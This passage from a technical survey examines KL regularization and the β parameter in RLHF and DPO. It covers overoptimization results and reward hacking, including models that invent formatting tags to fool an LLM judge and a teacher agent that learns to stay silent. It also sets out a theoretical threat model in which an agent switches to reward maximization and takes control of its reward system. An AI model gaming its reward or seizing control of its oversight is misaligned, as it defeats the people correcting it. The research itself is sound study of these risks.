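DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries. They tried seven values of β each for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops pushing a pair apart once the gap is large enough. The gold reward was the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

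Lower values of β led to larger divergences, and win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. In most runs with weak regularization, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse, while the divergence kept increasing. A developer who lowered β and trained for the usual full pass would have ended up with a worse model than one from earlier in the run.

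Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. But their best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the divergence), fit about as well. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate as divergence grows, but they don't show which formula is right.

The training method and model size both affected how close a given β kept the model to its reference. At the same β, models trained with IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than those trained with DPO or SLiC and over-optimized less, as expected from IPO's finite target gap. The largest model showed little or no over-optimization with IPO. The smallest moved much farther from its reference under the same settings and began to over-optimize almost immediately.

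The models learned, in part, to write longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in DPO's implicit reward could be predicted from response length alone. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to the reference. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when its capacity is limited or it is held close to the reference. If so, strong regularization reduces the total change but may direct a larger share of it toward superficial habits. The measurement does not show how much longer the responses became.

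DPO with a length penalty still over-optimized, perhaps more severely than ordinary DPO, and it performed worse than ordinary DPO at small divergences from the reference model. The models must also have been exploiting something other than length.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimization in these methods to probability shifting to responses that nobody compared, a shift the losses do not penalize. They demonstrated this with a small network that chose paths through a tree and was trained on a single preference. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths absent from the training data. The trend was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, so even a fifty-fold increase in β did not reliably prevent the shift.

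Two statistics usually tracked during training, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs, did not predict the quality of the model's summaries within a given model size.

### How much distance the data can support

A better proxy should allow more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of adding preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a simplified model. Every possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy K nats from the reference, which knows nothing about the rewards. However the developer uses the data, the average gain in gold reward is at most

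σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

If the reward of a response is normally distributed under the reference model with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The tilted distribution reaches this limit when the proxy is perfect.

M imposes a limit because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data carry no information about responses outside this set. Even someone who knew the exact rewards of the covered responses could do no better than choose the best one, and the largest of n normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

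Suppose p is 1%. With 3,000 comparisons, the data limit is 2.9σ, and a divergence above 4.1 nats cannot raise it. Using a hundred times as many comparisons, 300,000, raises the limit by less than half, to 4.2σ, and the corresponding divergence is 8.7 nats.

The paper recommends letting K grow in line with log(pM). If the proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the tilted distribution is s²/(2β²) nats from the reference, and the matching β is 0.35s for the smaller dataset and 0.24s for the larger one. More data therefore justify only slightly weaker regularization. The bound gives the point where gains must stop, but not how quickly gold reward falls beyond it.

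To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward it could produce on new prompts. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while M itself explained 57%. Log M explained 99.0%, but the square root fit better in tests with the larger proxies. The law also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

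These experiments all used best-of-N or reweighted samples instead of training a policy, so the divergence stayed below about 9 nats, while Ono and colleagues' runs reached 100. They also increased M by adding new prompts, with the same number of comparisons on each, so the result combines the benefits of more labels and more varied prompts.

### When weak regularization wins

The best β depends on how rare and how serious the proxy's errors are. In the example with confident nonsense, if the overrated responses make up one in a million of the reference model's outputs instead of one in a thousand, the best β falls from 0.35 to about 0.15, and the peak gold reward rises from 0.49 to 0.97. With a good enough proxy, lowering β may raise the gold reward across the whole range a developer tries.

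A short run can have the same result with a worse proxy, because training ends before the policy reaches the peak. A strong penalty then only slows improvement. Both explanations may apply to a sweep by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They used online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs of responses from the current policy, to train Qwen3 models to write short stories. The preferences came from a generative reward model, a language model that reads both stories and names the better one. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

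They tried β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, and rated the checkpoints on the Elo scale. The peak gold rating was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002, a gap at which the better checkpoint should win about 99% of comparisons. The weakest regularization gave the best result, with no clear loss in gold reward, although β = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

Raychev and colleagues decline to use the divergences recorded in the sweep to identify how far a model can safely move from the reference model. The recorded values at the two peaks were 0.061 and 0.887, but the analysis software had smoothed the divergences before saving them. Some of the saved values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

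The ratings in the sweep also stop at step 260. In a longer run with a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked around step 320. By step 460, its rating from its own judge had risen from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating had fallen from 803 to 501. Judges that gave a verdict directly, like the one in the sweep, usually led to smaller declines, but the best β might still have been higher if the sweep had run longer.

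High gold ratings also failed to reveal a loss of variety. In one of the main runs, 94% of the stories from the best-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. The gold judge compared stories for the same prompt, so it could not penalize an opening that recurred across prompts. Tuning with a β chosen for its gold rating can therefore remove much of the reference model's variety without any sign of over-optimization.

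Ackermann and colleagues ran a more direct test of how the quality of the reward matters. They trained Qwen 2.5 chat models on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One was a program that compared the final answer with the correct one and also checked the format. The other replaced the program's check of the answer with a score from a small language model, which had the correct answer but could still make mistakes. The table gives the trained models' true accuracy:

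| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the program scored answers, the penalty reduced the small model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. When the judge scored them, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after training without a penalty. Models trained this way learned to write extra brackets and invented formatting tags that earned high scores for wrong answers. The penalty prevented most of this damage.

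A strong penalty can be worse than none, even when the reward accepts some wrong answers. The penalty preserves the reference's mix of accepted answers, including those that exploit a flaw in the check. In the setting studied in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training could improve on that mix because what the model learned on some prompts made exploits less common on others. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

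## What changes when β is varied in DPO

The best β in published DPO experiments ranges from 0.001 to 5. The experiments use different models, data and learning rates, each of which can change the best value. The sweeps below measure accuracy, confidence in wrong answers, and whether training collapses. They report results for each β but not the KL divergence reached, so they show the effect of changing β within one training recipe, not the effect of a given distance from the reference model.

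### Peak accuracy and collapse

The case for a very small β comes from Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that had learned from a stronger model's correct solutions. For DPO they used 53,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution by the stronger model. Before DPO, the small model solved about 77% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. DPO raised that to the following peaks:

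| β | Learning rate | Peak accuracy | Rest of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9% | collapsed |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 80.3% | stable |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 78.3% | stable |

Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger regularization makes training more stable but can limit peak accuracy. They lowered the learning rate as β rose to keep the first steps similar in size, but they trained with AdamW, which already largely cancels β out of the step size. The β = 0.1 run may therefore have learned less mainly because its learning rate was a hundred times lower than the β = 0.001 run's.

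A second comparison avoids this problem by tuning the learning rate separately for β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best peak for both, 82.3% for β = 0.001 and 81.2% for β = 0.01. Weaker regularization still scored higher, but each peak is the best of many checkpoints, and each score averages only four attempts per problem. The β = 0.01 run also peaked almost at the end of its single pass through the data, so it might have kept improving.

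Performance collapsed at a higher β in *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026). They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 SFT model on 209,000 preference pairs, at seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002. Standard DPO's average score on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering peaked near β = 0.02 and fell sharply below that. At β = 0.002, the model lost almost all its performance. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵, 50 times the rate that worked best for Xu's group and five times the rate Dutulescu and colleagues used when they compared DPO with other methods. With a lower learning rate, DPO might have worked at a smaller β.

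The effect of β also depends on the form of the loss. A rejected solution often contains correct steps, and standard DPO pushes down the probability of every token in it. Dutulescu and colleagues estimate, for each rejected token, whether pushing it down would also make the preferred response less likely, then multiply that token's log-ratio by a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. With these weights, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the average score from 42.0 to 47.8.

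Much of the protection came simply from pushing less hard against rejected responses. When every rejected token had a weight of 0.49, the score at β = 0.002 was still 45.7, and with random weights it was 44.5. The selective weights mattered most for code. On one programming test, the model scored 75% with selective weights, 62% with equal weights and 54% with random weights.

The loss formula suggests why a lower weight on the rejected response helps. If training lowers the log-probability of both responses in a pair by 10 nats, the standard DPO loss does not change. With a weight of 0.49 on the rejected response, the same shift lowers the weighted difference by 5.1 nats, so the loss rises. The weight therefore discourages making both responses less likely, which is what happened when Xu and colleagues' β = 0.001 run collapsed. In a similar remedy, they removed the reference model from the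 loss and gave incorrect solutions a weight of 0.8. Training then stayed stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where equal weights on correct and incorrect solutions led to collapse.

### Confident mistakes

A wrong answer is harder to catch when the model is sure of it, because a filter that flags uncertain answers will let it through. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already a chat model, for one pass over 3,000 preference pairs at three values of β:

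| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.25% | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| β = 0.2 | 7.16% | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| β = 0.1 | 7.32% | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| β = 0.05 | 7.64% | 46.8% | 0.389 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. All three measures get steadily worse as β falls, but the effects are small. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the number of confident errors by 106, from 1,595 to 1,701. Two sets of results for β = 0.1 with the same stated settings differ by only 11 errors, so the overall trend is probably real. The β = 0.2 model made only 20 fewer confident errors than the untuned one, which is weak evidence that DPO reduced them.

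Under the rule for weak tuning, halving β should roughly double each change from the reference model. Here, each halving multiplied the accuracy loss and the rise in calibration error by only about 1.5 to 1.7. A short training run could explain the smaller effect, because few preference pairs move far enough for β to slow them down.

Training for longer had a much larger effect than changing β. With β fixed at 0.1, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell by about four percentage points. The choice of data also mattered. One pass over 3,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset produced 1,718 confident errors, slightly more than halving β did.

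Huang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that stops widening a pair's gap Δ once βΔ reaches a ceiling. They set the ceiling lower for prompts where the reference model was unsure how to begin its answer. The number of confident errors stayed between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three values of β. It isn't clear why β made so little difference, because a ceiling on βΔ still allows a wider gap when β is smaller.

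Most of the overconfidence was already in the reference model. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral's base and chat models the same plain prompts, the base model made 63 confident errors and the chat model made 864.

### Unreliable preferences

The highest best value, β = 5, comes from Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*. They wanted to know whether a model can still learn from problems it always solves. They collected additions and subtractions that Qwen3-1.7B, a base model, had answered correctly in all eight attempts. The same model then compared its eight solutions two at a time, and DPO used the most and least preferred ones as a pair. The test consisted of 200 harder problems of the same kind:

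| β | Accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 53% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 6.5% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 26% |

The learning rate and the number of passes were the same in all five runs, although the batch size may have differed. At β = 0.1, a common default, DPO halved the model's accuracy. At β = 5, accuracy was three percentage points higher than before training, which could be chance with only 200 problems. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions did slightly better, at 14.6%.

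Hiss and colleagues suggest that noisy preferences are the reason. On these problems, the small model's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a 30-billion-parameter model (1 is perfect agreement). The sweep used only the small model's preferences, so it does not show whether a smaller β would have worked with a better judge.

Their explanation fits the Bayesian reading, in which unreliable evidence should shift the odds less. If a judge picks the better response 90% of the time, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9. If it is right 55% of the time, the ratio is 1.22. The logarithms of these ratios are about 2.2 and 0.2, so the second verdict should get about an eleventh of the weight.

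DPO would apply this discount automatically if many judges of each kind voted on every pair, because it would fit vote shares of 90% and 55%. With one verdict per pair, the vote share is always 100%, so DPO widens the gap to around 1/β however reliable the judge was. A developer can restore the discount by using a β eleven times larger for the weaker judge. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1/β multiplies the odds by about 22,000. At β = 5, it multiplies them by 1.22, which is about what a verdict from a judge who is right 55% of the time justifies.

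Kruzhilov's formula sets β to the KL coefficient divided by the label noise, so noisier labels give a smaller β. This applies when there are enough labels to estimate the vote shares, because noise then pulls the shares toward 50% and makes the reward gaps look too small, which a smaller β corrects. With a single label per pair, the preferences look more certain than they are, so β has to be larger instead.

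Label quality may therefore explain much of the disagreement between Hiss's group and Xu's group, whose labels came from checking final answers. Response length probably contributes too. If the solutions averaged 5,000 tokens in one experiment and 200 in the other, the same change per token would require a β 25 times smaller in the first. The best values of β differ by a factor of 5,000, so length alone would leave a factor of 200 unexplained.

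### Giving each pair its own β

Datasets usually mix reliable labels with doubtful ones, which makes any single β a compromise. In *SP²DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set β separately for each of about 60,000 pairs. Three language models rated how large the difference between the two responses was and how confident they were that the label was right, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula for a pair is

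β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

A pair that differs by a plain factual error gets a β near 0.3, and a pair with a debatable difference in style gets one near 0.03. Under the Bayesian reading, the clear pair should get the smaller β, because clear evidence should count for more. He and colleagues describe a larger β as a stronger update, which is true at the start of training, when the clear pair pushes ten times as hard as the doubtful one. But the clear pair loses its influence sooner. Once both gaps exceed about 10 nats, the doubtful pair pushes harder, and at 30 nats it pushes more than 200 times as hard. Average gaps in Kruzhilov's sweep ranged from 12 to 152 nats, so real runs can pass the 10-nat crossover.

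Multiplying each pair's loss by a fixed weight would avoid this reversal, because a weight scales the loss's slope without changing the gap at which the slope fades. Another option is to keep one β and treat a label with reliability q as if a fraction q of votes favored the chosen response. The loss then has its minimum at a gap of log[q/(1 − q)]/β, which is wider for more reliable labels, as the Bayesian reading requires.

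He et al. tested their per-pair method on four chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and compared them with the best single β out of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their default schedule, which combines all the ratings, scored 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points lower than the best single β on the three models for which they report it. The best of several schedules scored higher on two models, by 1.1 and 0.1 points, and lower on the other two. That last comparison favors the per-pair method, because they picked the best schedule using the same benchmark.

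The default schedule beat randomly assigned values of β on all three models, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The ratings therefore seem to carry useful information, unless the gain came from a difference in the average β.

### Other values of β without retraining

Every value in a sweep normally requires its own training run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to approximate other values by combining the reference model with a single tuned one. Suppose the tuned model has reached the optimum for β:

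log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Now average the two models' log-probabilities, with weight λ on the tuned model:

(1 − λ) log π_ref(y) + λ log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + λ r(y)/β − λ log Z

The last term is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, leaving the tilted distribution for β/λ. Setting λ to 0.5 therefore doubles β and setting it to 2 halves β, without requiring knowledge of the reward. In the earlier refusal example, the reference model refused 30% of the time and the optimum for β = 0.1 refused 98%. Mixing the two log-odds with λ = 0.2 gives a refusal rate of 54%, which is the optimum for β = 0.5.

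Rescaling over all possible responses is impossible in practice, so Liu and colleagues mix the models one token at a time. A model computes a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The mixed model draws its next token from

softmax[(1 − λ) h_ref + λ h_tuned]

where h_ref and h_tuned are the two models' logits.

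This is an approximation, because the right probability for a token depends on the rewards of everything that could follow it. Suppose the first token determines whether a response is a refusal, and the reference model refuses half the time. Half of its refusals are well written and score 1, the other half are clumsy and score −1, and compliant answers score 0. The optimum for β = 1 refuses 61% of the time. For β = 1/3, the optimum refuses 91% of the time, but mixing token by token with λ = 3 gives only 79%. The error is smaller with stronger regularization. For β = 2, the optimum refuses 53% of the time and mixing gives 55%.

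Liu and colleagues found in experiments that included summarization and dialogue that mixed models behaved much like models retrained at the corresponding β. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to write a response, so they suggest using the method to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead avoids the extra time and memory by training a single model to imitate the mixture.

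The derivation assumes that the tuned model is at its optimum. If training stopped early or collapsed, mixing scales whatever changes training made, and the result may differ from what a new run at another β would produce.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method by prompting mixtures of the chat model Zephyr-7B and its reference model for instructions on making a fake credit card. With λ = 0, the response gave instructions. With λ = 1/6, the response expressed disapproval but still offered a general overview, and with λ = 1 it advised against the idea. With λ = 10, the response began to lose coherence. This example used a single prompt. None of the DPO sweeps described here measured how β affects refusal rates, agreement with false claims, political lean or obedience to written rules.

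With mixing, such a sweep would take little compute for any model whose reference and tuned checkpoints are both public. In Blank and colleagues' test, for example, Olmo 3 gave in to challenges 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. If every question behaved like the average and the DPO checkpoint were at its optimum, doubling β would lower the 32% to about 20%. Researchers could check that prediction first with a mixture and then with one retrained model.

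## Why a small divergence can still permit bad behaviour

A tuned model that is only a fraction of a nat from its reference behaves like it on most responses but can behave very differently on a few. The KL divergence is an average over the tuned model's responses, so a drastic change in a small share of them adds little to it. Suppose the reference model gives dangerous advice once in a million responses. A tuned model that gives it 1.2% of the time can be as little as 0.1 nats away, and one that gives it 9.5% of the time can be as little as 1 nat away.

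Whether training would produce such a model depends on the reward given to rare responses. It also matters whether the reference model is a safe standard, since it only approximates the people it learned from.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. Its results depend on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. As t grows, the chance of exceeding t eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one, such as personal wealth.

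Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target average reward, however high, and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. One such policy raises the share of responses that score above a threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired increase in average reward. These responses score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average. As t rises, the required share falls and the divergence shrinks toward zero.

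For example, let one response in t³ score above t under the reference model, and raise that share to 10/t:

| Threshold t | Share above t, reference | Share above t, tuned | Gain in average proxy reward | KL from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |

If the tail were light instead, with a share of exp(−t) above t, the same step would require 9.7 nats of divergence at t = 100 and almost 10 at higher thresholds, for a gain of 10.

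The model in the last row answers as the reference does 99.9% of the time, so it keeps almost all of the reference's dispositions and adds a rare new one. If the enormous scores are errors, its answers are no better on average than the reference's, despite the gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name refers to the lack of real improvement, and the amount of harm depends on the remaining 0.1% of responses, which could be gibberish or something dangerous.

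With a heavy-tailed reward, raising β does not help in theory, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β. The tilted distribution therefore does not exist, and the regularized objective has no maximum.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises true quality without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any error. The highest-scoring responses are then mediocre ones with errors that raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence like this explains why Gao's group saw gold reward fall during over-optimization.

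### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

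Sampling rarely reaches the far tail of the reward distribution, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it in 1% of responses would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. If rewards were normally distributed, the tilted distribution at the same divergence would raise the average reward by about five standard deviations.

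These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical problem for these two models on ordinary text. They are weaker evidence about other reward models or stronger searches, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed total score also does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

The theorem proves that a bad policy exists, but not that training will find it. In the last row of the table, the reference model produces a suitable response once in a trillion attempts, far too rarely for an ordinary training run to sample one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

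Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but some true rewards are heavy-tailed, and clipping those creates a new error. For example, a trading agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both were clipped to the same reward.

### When the reference only imitates trusted people

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question the reference model instead of the reward. Developers would like the tuned model to stay close to people they trust, but the penalty keeps it close to a model trained to predict such people.

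KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Suppose the trusted people never delete a client's files, while a model that imitates them does so 1% of the time. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A tuned model that also deletes files 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

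Training the imitator to predict what people do reduces the divergence from the people to the imitator. That divergence barely changes when the imitator gives a little probability to acts that people never take. The penalty during preference tuning then limits the divergence from the tuned model to the imitator. Neither step limits the divergence from the tuned model to the people.

### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

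Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal Bayesian imitator still gives such acts some probability in new situations, so training a better imitator on more data would not fully solve this. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all computer programs that could have produced the data. A program of L bits has a prior weight of 2^−L, so short programs count for more.

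Some events have never occurred in the data, such as the arrival of a message dated 2040. For every program that models the trusted people, there is another that copies it until such an event occurs and then pursues maximal reward. The two programs make identical predictions about everything observed so far, so they fit the data equally well. The second needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward, the level of reward to aim for and a procedure for finding the right actions. Its weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.

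Across all these pairs, the programs that will switch when the event occurs have at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. Once it occurs, the imitator gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward maximizer gives it. The maximizer's divergence from the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

If Δ is 100, the total KL divergence comes to 69 nats, however many actions the maximizer then takes. For comparison, ordinary summarization runs by Ono and colleagues reached about 100 nats. The agent can also imitate people perfectly until the event, which adds no KL divergence and leaves its whole KL budget for afterwards.

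The limit on the maximizer's divergence does not depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data only reduces the number of simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe KL budget barely rises.

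As in the earlier discussion of personas, the agent in effect switches to another character, but this character has never appeared in the data. The imitator gives it some probability only because it cannot rule the character out. Cohen and colleagues worry about this because a capable agent might get near-maximal reward by taking control of the system that issues its rewards and stopping people from intervening.

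No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a neural network may give such programs much less weight than the theorem requires. Like the result on heavy tails, the theorem proves only that a policy exists. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the whole failure, so they tested part of the argument.

They also show that total variation distance, another common measure, would do worse than KL divergence. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Under a limit of 1%, a model could take the highest-reward action 1% of the time even if the reference never takes it. A finite limit on KL divergence would at least prevent the model from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference.

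### A teacher that falls silent

In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an agent played a teacher talking to a student. The Mixtral 8x7B base model wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

They first tried a constant KL penalty per token, as most developers do. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained four agents with a budget of 10 nats and three with a budget of 20, and discarded one 10-nat agent that had learned much less than the others.

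The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agents could not make that switch within their divergence limit, and they stayed silent less consistently.

Most of the KL divergence occurred in the first few turns. After several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing to send them added little to the divergence.

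GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the untuned model's transcripts better than the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time. It rated the 10-nat agents' transcripts better than the 20-nat agents' 82.3% of the time. The margins of error were about four percentage points.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that its reference does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were farther from real teachers than from Mixtral, as the argument predicts. But they did not measure this. Web text includes blank templates and broken transcripts, so Mixtral may have been predicting its training data accurately.

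The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a modest budget to push a predictor into a simple pattern that the predictor then continues. It does not test whether maximizing reward is itself a simple pattern, which the theorem also requires. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The evidence comes from one model, one task and six agents.

### Total and per-token budgets

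Cohen and colleagues then doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and trained the agents further with the same total budgets. This halved the allowed divergence per token, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the 20-nat agents. Empty replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents, even though a smaller allowance per token might be expected to keep each part of the conversation closer to normal.

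Most of the divergence from changing to a new pattern occurs once, at the switch, so a longer conversation lowers the average per token without undoing the change. Divergence concentrated in the first tokens may similarly affect refusals. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence.

A per-token limit also allows more total divergence as tasks get longer. At 0.05 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens can diverge by 5,000 nats, while 20 nats were enough to silence the teacher.

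A fixed limit on total divergence can instead be too strict. Over 100,000 tokens, a limit of 20 nats averages 0.0002 per token, which may be too little for many small improvements to the agent's work. The full 20 nats could still allow one harmful switch. A tight total limit is safer than a per-token one, but it does not distinguish useful changes from harmful ones.

### An imitator that asks for help

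The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a more cautious reference. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about what a person would do. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis gives it. Suppose three hypotheses about a doctor remain:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Average | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
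| Prescribe drug A | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Prescribe drug B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 29.7% | 20% |
| Falsify the record | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

The pessimistic probabilities add up to 80%. The imitator asks a person for help the other 20% of the time.

A hypothesis about the doctor counts as credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all more probable hypotheses. With a small enough α, the true hypothesis remains credible with high probability. As long as it does, the pessimistic probability of an action never exceeds the probability that the doctor would take it. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is then also within 10 nats of the doctor, and it cannot do anything the doctor would never do. Requests for help become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

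Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The method also needs people available to answer, and it may limit an agent that could do better than people.

Pessimism about the reward is easier to put into practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give cautious scores, then trains policies on it with PPO. Policies trained on the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained on the pessimistic model did better without it. Pessimism addresses errors in the reward but does not correct a reference model that gives probability to acts its demonstrators would never take.

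### Penalizing the probability ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the usual reference model but change the penalty. Where KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ² = average, over responses y sampled from π, of π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1

Raising a behaviour from probability q to a much larger share α adds about α log(α/q) to the KL divergence but α²/q to the chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, KL fell from 1.06 to 0.02 nats as the threshold rose, while chi-squared would rise from about 10,000 to a million. If the reward has standard deviation s under the reference model, no policy can raise the average reward by more than s times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound limits the reward gain only if s is finite. If one response in t^1.5 scored above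 t, s would be infinite and the chi-squared divergence would also shrink toward zero as the threshold rose.

*Correlated Proxies* extends this reasoning to true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. It proves that, in units of standard deviations,

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

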